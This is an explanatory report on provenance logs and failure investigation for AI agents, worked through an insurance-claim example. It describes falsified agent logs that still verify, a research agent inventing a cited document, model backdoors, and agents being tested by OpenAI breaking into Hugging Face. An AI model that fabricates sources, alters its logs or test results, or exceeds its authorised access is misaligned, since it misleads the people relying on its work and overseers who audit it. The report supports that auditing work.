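| Speed of outside evidence | Seconds | At the next checkpoint, such as hourly | At the next anchoring, plus about an hour on Bitcoin by the usual convention |
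| Following a link | Look up the hash, if there is an index | Ask the company that holds the record | Ask whoever holds the record |

Blockchains are mainly good at getting strangers to agree on a single version of events, such as which of two people received a coin that its owner tried to spend twice. Lineage records rarely need such agreement. Under SCITT, the contractor and an independent tester can register contradictory statements about the same model, and each reader decides whom to believe. The log has to preserve both statements, which a witnessed log can do.

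Anchoring helps in two situations. One is when the companies can't agree on enough witnesses they all trust, perhaps because they are in rival countries. The other is when someone will need to prove a record's date after the log, its keys and its witnesses are gone. In the second case, somebody must still have kept the record, because the blockchain holds only the root.

Neither situation applies to the burst-pipe claim. The contractor could register its attestation in a public log, where other customers can find mistakes. The insurer and the fraud company could keep their action records in private logs, with the regulator and a few unrelated organisations as witnesses.

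## What a valid record does not prove

Suppose the companies set up these logs and sign every record, and every check on the burst-pipe claim passes. These checks establish only the first two of the five properties that people expect a valid record to have.

| Property | What supports it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The record is unaltered | Hashes, and a log with witnesses | It was already wrong when the issuer entered it |
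| The named key signed it | A digital signature | A thief used the key |
| The statement is true | No general mechanism; hardware reports, proofs and reruns for some calculations | The calculation was correct but its inputs were false |
| Nothing was left out | No mechanism within the log; numbering, gateways and matching help | An action took a route that nobody recorded |
| The component is safe | No record; only testing and review | The tests missed the problem |

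Even the second property depends on keeping signing keys secure. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed design for agents that work across companies, promises that an agent can't deny an action in the log, but only if nobody has stolen its organisation's signing key. The documentation of *arcaeon-ledger*, a small logging tool, uses the phrase "a hallucination with a checksum" to warn that making a record tamper-evident doesn't make its contents true.

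### Valid provenance for malicious packages

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, which makes open-source tools for web developers. This took six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The attack, called Mini Shai-Hulud, spread to more than 170 packages, including some under the name of the AI company Mistral.

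SLSA (2026) explains why provenance checks didn't stop the attack on TanStack. The attackers had taken over the project's legitimate release pipeline, so the malicious packages came with cryptographically valid attestations that correctly named the build platform, source repository and release process. Users who accepted only packages from the expected builder would have accepted these too.

The SLSA project disputes several reports that the attestations were valid at its Build Level 3, which suggested that the framework's stronger protection had failed. npm, the registry that distributed the packages, provides only Level 2 provenance. Level 3 also requires builds to be isolated from one another and from the signing key. TanStack's pipeline lacked this isolation, and the SLSA project concludes that a platform with it would have blocked the attackers' route.

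SLSA is defending its own framework, but its Level 3 rules do forbid what happened here. Still, a valid signature doesn't show how well the platform isolates its builds, so users have to find that out separately. On GitHub, developers reach Level 3 by using a shared workflow, so the security of their builds also depends on whoever controls that workflow.

Isolation would not have fixed the unsafe workflow setting that first let the attackers in, and that setting is outside SLSA's scope. No provenance record could have shown that the pipeline was running the code TanStack intended. The platform accurately recorded a build that hostile code had corrupted. A dishonest producer is harder still to guard against, and SLSA lists this as a threat it can't directly mitigate.

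Evidence outside the provenance record could have exposed the attack. Both runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, so an alert for packages published by failed runs would have revealed the problem within minutes. An independent party that rebuilt the packages from source on its own machines could also have noticed that its files differed from the published ones.

The contractor's training job could fail in the same way. If an intruder's code runs inside the job, the platform can sign an accurate list of the base model, the script and the invoices, and the insurer still receives a model with a backdoor.

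A signature also doesn't define "safe". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim such as "our agent is safe" until someone specifies the policy, the actions and period the claim covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for judging it. The insurer could instead ask the contractor to show that the model reads the date correctly on at least 99% of a chosen set of British invoices. That test would probably have caught the burst-pipe error, which no signature could have done, but it could still miss a backdoor or a hidden trait inherited from model-written labels.

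### A faithful record of an invented document

Now change one fact in the burst-pipe claim. The document-reading agent gets the date right, but the fraud company still returns 88, because the customer supposedly claimed for the same pipe in 2024. This time the fraud company supplies its own action records:

- **F1.** A research agent searches a database of past claims and finds no match. It then writes a summary that cites a loss adjuster's report from 2024, complete with a reference number.
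- **F2.** The scoring agent reads the summary and returns 88.

The report doesn't exist. The research agent's model made it up.

Every record passes verification. The hash of F1's output matches F2's input, both companies' signatures are valid, and witnesses have signed checkpoints that cover all the entries. The employee has also signed the draft refusal, although an approval doesn't show what the person understood, as Zhao points out.

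F1 does contain a clue, because its inputs include an empty search result but no loss adjuster's report. An investigator who asks for the original will find that the reference number leads to no document. The companies could catch such cases automatically by requiring a hash and a retrievable source for every document an agent cites. *arcaeon-ledger* can store the hash and compare it with the source later. A mismatch may only mean that a web page has changed, and a match doesn't prove the document is genuine. If the research agent had saved its summary in the customer's file and another agent had fetched it from there, the hashes would have matched.

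Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a harsher version of this problem in *Hearsay*. They altered the software that runs a coding agent so that it changed a failed test into a pass before the result reached either the model or the agent's log. A separate log of the model's messages contained the same false result, which misled a model examining the run. But a log of the programs running on the computer had captured the test's exit code, a number that signals success or failure. That log revealed the failure in all 11 runs where there was one to hide. The insurer likewise needs evidence that didn't pass through the research agent, such as an answer from the company that supposedly commissioned the report.

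Valid records can also discourage people from looking for such evidence. The University of Pennsylvania paper *Secure network provenance* warns that false answers from compromised machines may lead operators to stop investigating an attack because everything looks fine. Models that read agents' logs can be overconfident too. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, three models overestimated by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points the share of their evidence that rested on something other than the agent's own words.

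### Why a log can't reveal what it never contained

A company may also leave out the record that matters. Suppose the insurer claims that an employee approves every payment, and offers its signed log as evidence. Zhao gives a short proof that no such log can be enough. Consider two possible histories:

- In history A, the agent makes two payments, both approved.
- In history B, it makes the same two payments and a third that nobody approved, and leaves the third out of the log.

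The log L is identical in both, so any rule f that reads only the log must give the same verdict:

L(A) = L(B), therefore f(L(A)) = f(L(B))

The insurer's claim is true in A and false in B, so a verdict of true or false would be wrong in one of them. The only sound answer is "undecided". Signatures, hash chains and witnesses don't help, because the third payment was never recorded.

It takes less to disprove the claim. One payment in the bank's records is enough if it is missing from a complete, independent list of approvals.

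Dai and colleagues showed that a falsified log can still pass verification. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made aider falsify the log as it worked. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invented a sentence in 14 others, and the chain verified in all 28. Logs can also be incomplete without deliberate tampering. SWE-agent, another coding agent, saved logs without some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 ordinary runs, because it had rejected certain replies and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. None of the 16 agent frameworks in the study kept a record that outsiders could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

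An entry can also contain too little detail to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that includes a database call but omits the query and the data returned. If R2 showed only that the agent had looked up a policy, nobody could tell whether it was the right customer's policy.

### Numbering the entries

Consecutive numbering is the simplest way to detect missing entries. If the fraud company numbers its signed replies to the insurer, and the insurer's log jumps from reply 4,117 to reply 4,119, then reply 4,118 is missing. Someone other than the party under suspicion should assign the numbers, because an insurer that numbered its own records could drop one and renumber the rest before the next checkpoint. Numbering also doesn't reveal deletions at the end of the log. If reply 4,118 was the latest, a log that stops at 4,117 looks complete until someone learns the true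 total.

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent recorders at five points: calls to models, calls to tools, messages between agents, changes to memory, and delegation of tasks. Each recorder numbers whatever passes through it. An action that takes another route never receives a number, so it leaves no gap in the numbering. Before a system starts work, its operator would therefore publish a signed list of the channels it records and those it knows it doesn't. Investigators could then distinguish missing evidence from evidence that nobody planned to collect. *HANSARD* is a design, and it leaves open whether companies could afford the system at full scale.

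### Recording at a gateway

The insurer can also send every payment through a gateway, a program outside the agent's control that records each request and decides whether to allow it. The gateway needs to save the record before it answers. Otherwise, it could approve a payment and then crash, losing the last few seconds of its log and leaving a shorter hash chain that is still valid.

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a system that saves a record of each decision before releasing it, and withholds the decision if the save fails. Across 70 runs and 155,946 requests, with crashes, network failures, full storage and other faults, every decision that reached a client was in the log. With a weaker database setting, which confirms a save before the record is safely on disk, five runs lost the records of seven decisions that clients had already received, but every chain still passed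 verification.

Saving the record first slows the system down. On a laptop, the system could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer organisation with acceptable delays. The insurer's 12,000 records a day amount to fewer than one a second even if they all fall within office hours, so the system is fast enough. The insurer still has to decide what happens when the log is unavailable. It can stop all payments, or let them go ahead and note the gap, which was the default in the product Shaw tested.

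The gateway's log shows what the gateway allowed, but an allowed payment may still have failed. In Shaw's tests, the log included 287 decisions for requests that got no answer and 4,548 that arrived after the client's deadline. The insurer would need the bank's statement to see which payments went through. That statement would also show payments that bypassed the gateway, for example through an old account someone forgot to close.

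### Matching both sides of a handoff

Comparing the insurer's records with the bank's or the fraud company's is an old idea in distributed computing. In *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), every computer keeps a secure record of the messages it sends and receives. If a fault affects a correctly working computer, the system eventually traces it to a faulty one, and a false accusation against a correct computer can always be disproved.

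The insurer and the fraud company would check their logs against each other. The insurer may have left out an exchange that appears only in the fraud company's log, and may have invented one that appears only in its own. A mismatch can have several causes. In Zhao's constructed example, an agent's signed log contains three emails, but the company's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

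Dai and colleagues measured how well matching works by comparing coding agents' logs with a separate log of the model's messages and the computer's activity. With rules fixed in advance, they found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In another test, a model that had only the agent's log noticed 49% of alterations, and a human panel noticed 37%. The model's provider had also stored copies of all 708 calls, which matched the separate log exactly. The insurer could ask its model company for the same evidence about R5, if that company keeps such copies.

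*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a scheme in which the service that receives an agent's request signs a record of it, encrypts the record for the agent's owner and publishes it in a transparency log. This takes about half a millisecond. Figuera acknowledges that no services had adopted the scheme, and that if an owner had twenty records, the log's operator could return only ten and still pass every check.

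Comparing two companies' logs does not expose a false record if both companies agreed to falsify it. Suppose the insurer wants a pretext to refuse expensive claims, and the fraud-detection company signs scores for checks it never ran. The two logs match, and the witnesses find nothing wrong with the checkpoints. *Security Approaches for Data Provenance in the Internet of Things* (2024), a literature review, describes the general form of this attack, in which neighbours in a chain insert forged records between themselves.

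Only someone outside the arrangement can expose it. For example, if the fraud company normally runs its checks on another company's hosted model, that company will have no record of checks that were never run. Sardianos and colleagues accept that nobody can defeat a colluding recorder from within its own organisation. At best, investigators can find a conflict with records kept elsewhere. Under their rules, an investigator may name a responsible party only if independent recorders in separate organisations support the finding.

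### The accountability argument

People who design transparency logs don't promise that the entries are true. Birkholz and colleagues argue that a log holds dishonest issuers accountable, even though it can't stop them. Issuers that care about their reputation will check their statements before signing, and nobody can frame an issuer that keeps control of its key. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same case for companies that sign records of their own agents' actions. The signature commits the company to the record's accuracy, though it doesn't prove that an action happened. If the fraud company signed F1, it couldn't later deny having cited the invented report.

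Records also help investigators narrow down where an error occurred. Without F1 and F2, the insurer would have only a score and a reason, and the error could be anywhere in the fraud company's system. Dai and colleagues found that models could identify the software fault an agent had been working on in 74–91% of runs when they had the agent's log, but in at most 17% when they had only the finished code. Records can help in this way even if no one is punished, though a falsified log could mislead investigators.

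Accountability requires more than a signature. The Free Haven project on anonymous publishing observes that traders have long relied on reputation and law to keep each other honest, and that both work because the parties know who they are dealing with.

An anonymous issuer can escape both. Suppose the contractor had started from an altered copy of the laboratory's model, uploaded under a pseudonym. The uploader's key connects that model to everything else signed with it, so one bad model casts doubt on the rest. But the uploader can create a new key in seconds and start again. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes an identity system for China in which a pseudonymous agent could be traced to a person through legal proceedings. If the agent causes harm outside the system, investigators still need conventional evidence.

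Signatures can also lead to a victim instead of the attacker, as they led to TanStack in the Mini Shai-Hulud attack. Companies that used TanStack's packages were harmed too. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes an intrusion into the company's GitHub environment, although the attackers didn't reach its customers' production systems.

A valid record can identify an issuer that is insolvent and can't pay. If the contractor goes bankrupt in May, its attestation still shows which model the insurer should withdraw, and the contractor's other customers can use it to check their own models. But the insurer still owes the burst-pipe customer her money and has little chance of recovering it from the contractor. The threat of a lawsuit also does little to deter a company that already expects to fail.

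If the company that sold the invoices is abroad, its signature may be good evidence, but the insurer needs a court with power over the seller and a way to enforce the judgment. The insurer also has no contract with the seller, and would have to prove that the seller's data caused the loss. Sardianos and colleagues note that the EU has withdrawn a proposed directive that would have let courts presume causation in some cases. The insurer would do better to have a contract with the contractor that makes the contractor liable for the seller's statements and requires insurance in case the contractor can't pay.

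## Using the records after something goes wrong

Even incomplete records can help with two kinds of search. In a forward search, investigators start from a faulty component and look for everything made from it, as a carmaker does when it recalls cars with a bad part. In a backward search, they start from a bad result and look for its cause. The insurer has to search backward to explain the burst-pipe refusal, then forward to find other customers whose dates the same model misread.

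### Recalling a tainted dataset

Suppose the insurer learns on 20 April that the bought invoices taught its document-reading model to read dates the American way. It has used the model since 1 March on 2,000 claims a day, or 100,000 claims in all. A program can find everything derived from the invoices like this:

```
affected = {invoice set}
to_check = [invoice set]

while to_check is not empty:
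    take an item x from to_check
    for each record that lists x as an input:
        for each output y of that record:
            if y is not in affected:
                add y to affected and to to_check
```

Because action records link only to earlier ones, the insurer first builds an index that lists, for each hash, the records that used it. This takes one pass through the 600,000 records in its log. The search then spreads out in rounds:

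| Round | What the search adds | Who holds the records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The February version of the invoice reader | Contractor |
| 2 | Copies and adaptations of that model, at the insurer and at the contractor's other customers | Insurer, contractor, other customers |
| 3 | The dates and amounts those models extracted, including R1 | Insurer, other customers |
| 4 | Fraud scores such as R4 and decisions such as R5 | Insurer, fraud company |
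| 5 | Notes in the orchestrating agent's memory, and anything the fraud company saved from these claims | Insurer, fraud company |

A forward search across several companies is harder than a backward one. Each record lists its parents, so an investigator working backward knows whom to ask next. But the company that sold the invoices has no record of the contractor's customers. It can warn the contractor, which can warn the insurer, and each company must then search its own log. If the contractor ignores the warning, none of its customers hears about the problem.

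### How one missing link hides a branch

Suppose the insurer's engineers made a smaller, quantised copy of the invoice reader in March, and this copy reads 40% of the claims. If nobody recorded the conversion, the search misses the copy and finds only 60,000 of the 100,000 claims, with no sign that the other 40,000 are missing.

Some missing links do less damage because there is another way round. R5 drew on R1 directly and also through R4. If each link is present with probability p, independently of the others, a search that has reached R1 also reaches R5 with probability

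1 − (1 − p)(1 − p²)

For p = 0.9, this is 98%. The quantised copy has only one link to its parent, so there is a 10% chance of losing all 40,000 claims at once. The insurer should therefore take most care over records of model conversions and retraining, which are few but have many descendants. It can also run an ancestry test on every model in use that has no recorded parent.

Inconsistent names can also hide a branch. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested agents in a simulated online shop, where some tasks were product recalls. An old product code hides some of the affected orders, a bundle hides others, and a later memo adds another production lot. The equivalents for AI are a model listed under an old name, a model merged into another, and a second bad dataset found after the search, and hashes solve only the first of these problems.

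A company can miss a branch of a model's lineage even within its own systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI then withdrew the family of research models mainly responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff had reported all workloads using that family shut down by 23 July. Two days later the company stopped training and running the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the family. That checkpoint had been getting little traffic.

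### Descended from bad data, but not necessarily harmed

A complete search would find 100,000 claims, but most of those customers have lost nothing. Swapping the day and month gives a different valid date only if the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month. That is true of 12 × 12 − 12 = 132 of the 365 dates in a year, or 36%. If the invoice dates are spread evenly, at most about 36,000 claims could have the wrong date.

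Most of those errors would have made no difference to the decision. The insurer can swap the day and month in each of these claims and check whether the repair date moves across the policy's start date or any other date its rules depend on. Suppose this leaves 900 claims, of which the insurer refused or reduced 250. Employees can review those 250 by hand, which they couldn't do for 100,000.

This shortcut works because the insurer knows what the fault looks like. If the invoices had contained a backdoor with an unknown trigger, the insurer could not filter the claims this way and might have to run all 100,000 through a clean model and compare the results. If the fault were a missing licence, every model trained on the invoices could be a legal problem, even if it read dates correctly.

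### Asking a model to find the mistake

An investigator working backward from R5 has only four earlier steps to check. Many agent runs are much longer, so researchers have tried giving the log to a language model and asking which step went wrong.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built the first benchmark for this, called Who&When. It contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They define a mistake as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. In symbols, let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the same run with agent i's action at step t corrected. The mistake is decisive if

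Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts as the cause. In the burst-pipe claim, that would be R1, so the document-reading agent would be responsible.

Three experts spent 84 hours between them labelling the failures. They judged from the logs what a correction would have done, without running the systems again, and each was unsure about 15–30% of their labels. Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the labelled mistakes in three ways. It could read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake, or repeatedly choose the half of the log that contained the mistake. These are the averages over both kinds of system in the benchmark, with and without the correct answer to the task:

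| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

GPT-4o was fairly good at identifying the agent responsible for a failure but barely beat chance at identifying the step. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the step. They did better when their results were combined across many failures, and all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in one widely used system. Combined results can help an engineer decide what to fix, but they don't help a customer who wants to know about one claim.

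Newer models score much higher. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested several on the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best step accuracy on the short logs, at 52%, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the best on the long ones, at 39%. Claude Opus 5 was best at naming the agent, with 67% on short logs and 82% on long ones. All the scores are whole multiples of 1/63 for short logs and 1/28 for long ones, so the test sets probably contained only 63 and 28 logs. Each of the two leads in step accuracy would then be a single log.

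Zheng and colleagues also looked inside small open-weight models for information missing from their answers. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity at each step and estimates whether that step is the mistake. With the best prompt, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights found the right step in 14% of short logs, while the probe on that model found it in 48%. They then strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that attend to the mistake and the parts that write the answer, which raised the model's own score to 30%.

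They conclude that models contain more information about the failing step than their answers show. This may be true, but the comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark and the prompted models were not. The probe may therefore have partly learned which kinds of step the annotators tend to blame.

### When the answer key is uncertain

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, re-examined 29 of the Who&When failures and found the label uncertain in 14, for reasons that sometimes overlapped. In nine, the system had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In five, two agents shared the fault. For example, an orchestrating agent told a web-browsing agent to click a button that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error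 at the labelled step.

GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, so some of the apparent failures in this benchmark are disagreements over questions with no single right answer. The burst-pipe claim also has no single right answer, because the document-reading agent misread the date, but the orchestrating agent could have noticed the invoice's ambiguous date format and asked a person to check.

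A model can also match the labels for the wrong reason. Canale and Soulis cite research showing that on several existing benchmarks, always naming the last step is right 67–96% of the time.

### Why the order of events is not enough

The order of entries in a log can't rule out any earlier step as a possible cause. Parent links rule out some steps, but they can't show that a result the agent used affected its decision. The orchestrating agent looks up a policy clause before nearly every decision, including decisions to pay, so finding R3 before a refusal is no evidence that the clause caused the refusal.

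Counting many cases doesn't show which part of an agent's history caused a failure. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) studied how harmful instructions reached agents in a collection of attacks. The instructions came in a reply from an outside service in 85% of the successful attacks, but also in 85% of the test tasks, so the figure doesn't show that such replies are especially dangerous. After they adjusted for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service replies as for local files, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data showed no clear difference.

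An insurer could make the same error by blaming the fraud company because it was involved in 90% of wrongful refusals. If the company scores 90% of all claims, it would be involved in about 90% of wrongful refusals even if its scores made them no more likely.

### Changing one step and running the rest again

A counterfactual re-run tests a suspected cause directly. The investigator restores the system to its state just before the suspect step, changes that step, and lets the agents continue.

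Ma and colleagues automated this with DoVer, a program that divides a failed run into its separate attempts, asks a model to suggest a mistake in each, edits the instruction or plan at that point, and reruns the rest three times. They count a suggested mistake as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed, and as refuted if the agents carry out the edit but make little or no further progress.

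| Tasks | Re-runs that succeeded | Suspicions validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, AssistantBench questions | 17.6% | 15% | 14% | 67% |
| Who&When, GAIA questions | 17.6% | 16% | 21% | 58% |
| Easier GAIA questions | 27.5% | 35% | 24% | 29% |

The remaining cases were partly validated. On a set of mathematics problems, 49% of re-runs succeeded.

DoVer refuted one suspicion that an agent had failed because it never opened a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and when DoVer told it to do so again, it complied and the task still failed. A model that only read the log could not have tested its suspicion this way. Inconclusive results often came from agents that couldn't follow the edit. One browsing agent, for example, had no way to jump to the bottom of a page. After the researchers added that function and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer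 solved three tasks that had been inconclusive.

A successful re-run may still be luck, because a language model can get a task right on its second try with no help. Canale and Soulis therefore run a control. They restore the run twice, once with the proposed correction and once with the agent's original action, and continue each version five times:

causal repair = success rate with the correction − success rate with the original action

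In one study that picked steps at random and changed nothing, 27.7% of the re-runs still succeeded, and the study cites another dataset where the figure was 6.9%. Ma and colleagues' main results for DoVer give no such figure. At 27.7%, a useless edit would pass DoVer's two-out-of-three rule 19% of the time, and at 6.9% it would pass 1% of the time. Some of DoVer's validated suspicions could therefore be accidents, but without a control we can't tell how many.

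Canale and Soulis tested 13 recent models on 62 failures that the original agents rarely recovered from on their own. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points with one corrected action, although none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. A model's agreement with a label was a poor guide to how well it repaired failures. GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth, but it would have ranked first if models had been scored by how often they chose the step most other models chose.

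One failure shows how precise the correction has to be. An agent handling compensation for late deliveries either didn't e-mail the customer or sent an incomplete e-mail. Nine models corrected the e-mail step, and for each of them four or five of the five re-runs succeeded, compared with one in five without the correction. Another model instead changed a refund one step earlier, and none of its re-runs succeeded, compared with three of five when the refund was left unchanged.

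### Dividing the effect between two causes

The insurer left one combination out of its replays of the burst-pipe claim, the correct date with the score still at 88. Suppose it runs that combination 100 times and gets 40 refusals. The fraud company returns the same neutral score when it gets the correct date.

| | Score of 88 | Neutral score |
|---|---|---|
| Misread date | 95 | 80 |
| Correct date | 40 | 5 |

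Correcting the date but keeping the score at 88 cuts refusals by 55, which is the date's direct effect. Its full effect is 90, and the other 35 comes through the score. An investigator who edits only the text the orchestrating agent sees would measure the 55 and miss the 35. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that if a mistake has already changed something else, correcting only the agent's history creates a situation that might never arise in practice.

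*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values to share out an effect among steps that interact. A Shapley value averages what each cause adds over every order in which the causes could be introduced. For two causes this gives:

misread date: ½ × [(95 − 40) + (80 − 5)] = 65

score of 88: ½ × [(95 − 80) + (40 − 5)] = 25

The shares add up to 90, the full difference between 95 refusals and 5. But the formula treats the score as an independent cause, even though the fraud company gave a score of 88 only because it had received the wrong date. The parent link from R4 to R1 shows this, so the insurer needs the graph as well as the re-runs. *Causal Agent Replay* has been tested only on artificial examples with known causes.

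### What a re-run needs from the records

Ordinary message logs don't contain enough to restore a run. Ma and colleagues therefore couldn't use the published Who&When logs and had to repeat the tasks, saving the system's state at every step. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, adds that snapshots of the environment and the random seeds are needed because of hidden state, irreversible actions and changing outside services.

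Fuller records help even without a re-run. According to *ReCast* (2026), TraceElephant, a benchmark from April 2026, keeps each action's input, the model's output, the tool calls and the agents' settings. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, reports that models identify the step responsible for a failure more accurately when they have all this information, and that re-running improves their accuracy further. The tests covered three agent systems.

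A snapshot can look complete but omit something needed to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and continued each one with a fixed script instead of a language model. Five restored copies of each state behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had matching hashes but left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched the original.

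The insurer should therefore re-run the claim unchanged and check that the result matches what happened in April before it trusts any edited run. With a hosted model it can't expect the same words each time, so it has to compare how often each decision occurs over many runs. It should do all this in a test copy of the system so that the re-runs don't send real letters or payments.

### Two companies, one incident

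Within one company, the backward search starts from a known system, but after the intrusion at Hugging Face, the company didn't know whose agents it was looking for. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an autonomous system of agents and states that the company didn't know which model was behind it.

Hugging Face had a good record of what the agents did because it had recovered their logs from an outside machine they had used and could compare these with logs from its own data-processing servers and API. Its later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. Most of the actions failed and led nowhere (Fortune, 2026), so a chronological list would have hidden the few that mattered. Hugging Face used an open-weight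 model to analyse the log, which took hours instead of the usual days.

OpenAI had records of its test runs, alerts from its own network, and files that its investigators saved from an account at another company, where the agents had stored material. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. An internal alert on 19 July led it to investigate its agents, and on 20 July the two companies compared what they had:

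| Clue | Hugging Face's records | OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| Login credentials | Two that it had already replaced during its response | The same two, among the saved files |
| Storage account | Appeared in its investigation | The account the saved files came from |
| Server name | Appeared in its investigation | One of OpenAI's own servers |

Any one of these could have had another explanation, but together they made a strong case. OpenAI (2026) publicly confirmed its models' involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

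If every request had carried a signed identifier naming the agent's operator, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI directly. That might have saved the four days between the disclosure and the match, and perhaps more, since the last recorded action was on 13 July. An identifier for each run would also have helped to tell the agents apart. Hugging Face's timeline refers to a single agent, whereas OpenAI describes many agents in separate test runs. These identifiers would not have shortened the work of establishing what the 17,600 actions had done.

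Agents that exceed their instructions can't be relied on to identify themselves, so the operator's network would have to add the identifier and every machine that relayed the traffic would have to pass it on. It is doubtful that this would have happened here, because the agents used outside machines. Even a perfect identifier would have led Hugging Face only as far as OpenAI. OpenAI's own records were needed to establish that two models were involved and that the internal research model was responsible for most of the activity.

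## Names, volume and confidentiality: the technical obstacles to sharing

Hugging Face and OpenAI could match their records because some identifiers appeared in both. Companies that share an AI component often have no identifier in common. The contractor and its customers could know the document-reading model by several names:

| Name | Example | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Repository name | `contractor/invoice-reader` | Whatever files the contractor keeps there now |
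| File hash | `9f2c...e41a` | One exact file |
| Alias | `invoice-reader-latest` | Whichever version the contractor currently points it to |
| Quantised copy | `invoice-reader-4bit`, with its own hash | A rounded version that one customer made |

Suppose another customer notices the date error first and warns everyone about `9f2c...e41a`. The insurer finds the original file but misses the quantised copy that reads 40% of its claims. If the customer instead warns about `contractor/invoice-reader`, the warning also covers the corrected model that the contractor uploads in May, and some customers will withdraw a model that works.

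### Package URLs and signed aliases

Files that behave identically can have different hashes. Saving the same weights in another format changes the hash, and so does editing a description stored inside the file. The contractor can avoid this problem by also publishing a hash of the weights alone, taken in a fixed order. That hash doesn't help with the quantised copy, which still needs a signed record of its conversion.

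Conversely, names can make unrelated things look like one product. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, describe two packages, `slack-mcp-server` and `slack-mcp-server-v2`, that strangers published when Slack had no official MCP server. A listing in the MCP registry wouldn't have shown that either package was official, because a developer only has to prove control of a code repository or a web domain to get one. Errico and colleagues also cite an unofficial server for the e-mail service Postmark that secretly copied every outgoing e-mail to attackers.

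A package URL is a standard one-line name that gives a component's source, publisher and version. For the laboratory's model it could be:

`pkg:huggingface/laboratory/open-weight-base@4c1d...77e0`

The part of a package URL after the @ identifies one saved state of the repository, so the URL still leads to the same files after the laboratory uploads new ones. SPDX and CycloneDX both accept package URLs. The insurer's bill of materials named the base model without a version, which a package URL would have supplied. But the version part is optional, nobody signs the URL, and a copy of the model on another site has a different URL.

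An alias such as `invoice-reader-latest` lets the insurer use each new delivery without editing its software. To make the alias traceable, the contractor can sign a timestamped statement each time the alias is pointed to a new file, giving that file's hash. If the contractor registers these statements in a transparency log, an investigator can look up which file the alias pointed to at 14:02 on 9 April.

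### When a hosted model changes behind its name

The hosted model's provider could sign statements like these too, but customers would have to trust the statements or ask for a hardware report. An agent's certificate doesn't solve the problem. In Zhou's scheme, the certificate identifies the model by provider, name and version, so it stays valid if the provider changes the weights but keeps the same name and version.

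Without such statements, the insurer has to compare the model's answers with ones it saved earlier. If it does this monthly and a check fails, the model could have changed at any time since the last check, so the insurer can't be sure which version handled up to 60,000 claims. Small changes may also go unnoticed. By Zhou's formula for repeated checks, the insurer needs about 460 passes in a row to be 99% confident that no more than 1% of similar prompts would fail. A change that affected only claims with ambiguous dates could stay below that 1%.

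### Ten million records a day

The insurer's 12,000 records a day are easy to store. Suppose the fraud company serves many insurers with 1,000 agents, each taking 10,000 steps a day. If a record takes up one kilobyte, and the prompt and output behind it take up 50, then

records: 1,000 × 10,000 × 1 KB = 10 GB a day

content: 1,000 × 10,000 × 50 KB = 500 GB a day

That is 3.65 terabytes of records and 182.5 terabytes of content a year. At two US cents per gigabyte a month, a fairly typical list price for cloud storage, a year's content would cost about $3,700 a month to keep. Signing isn't a bottleneck either, since a laptop could write all ten million records in 75 minutes at the speed Zhou measured.

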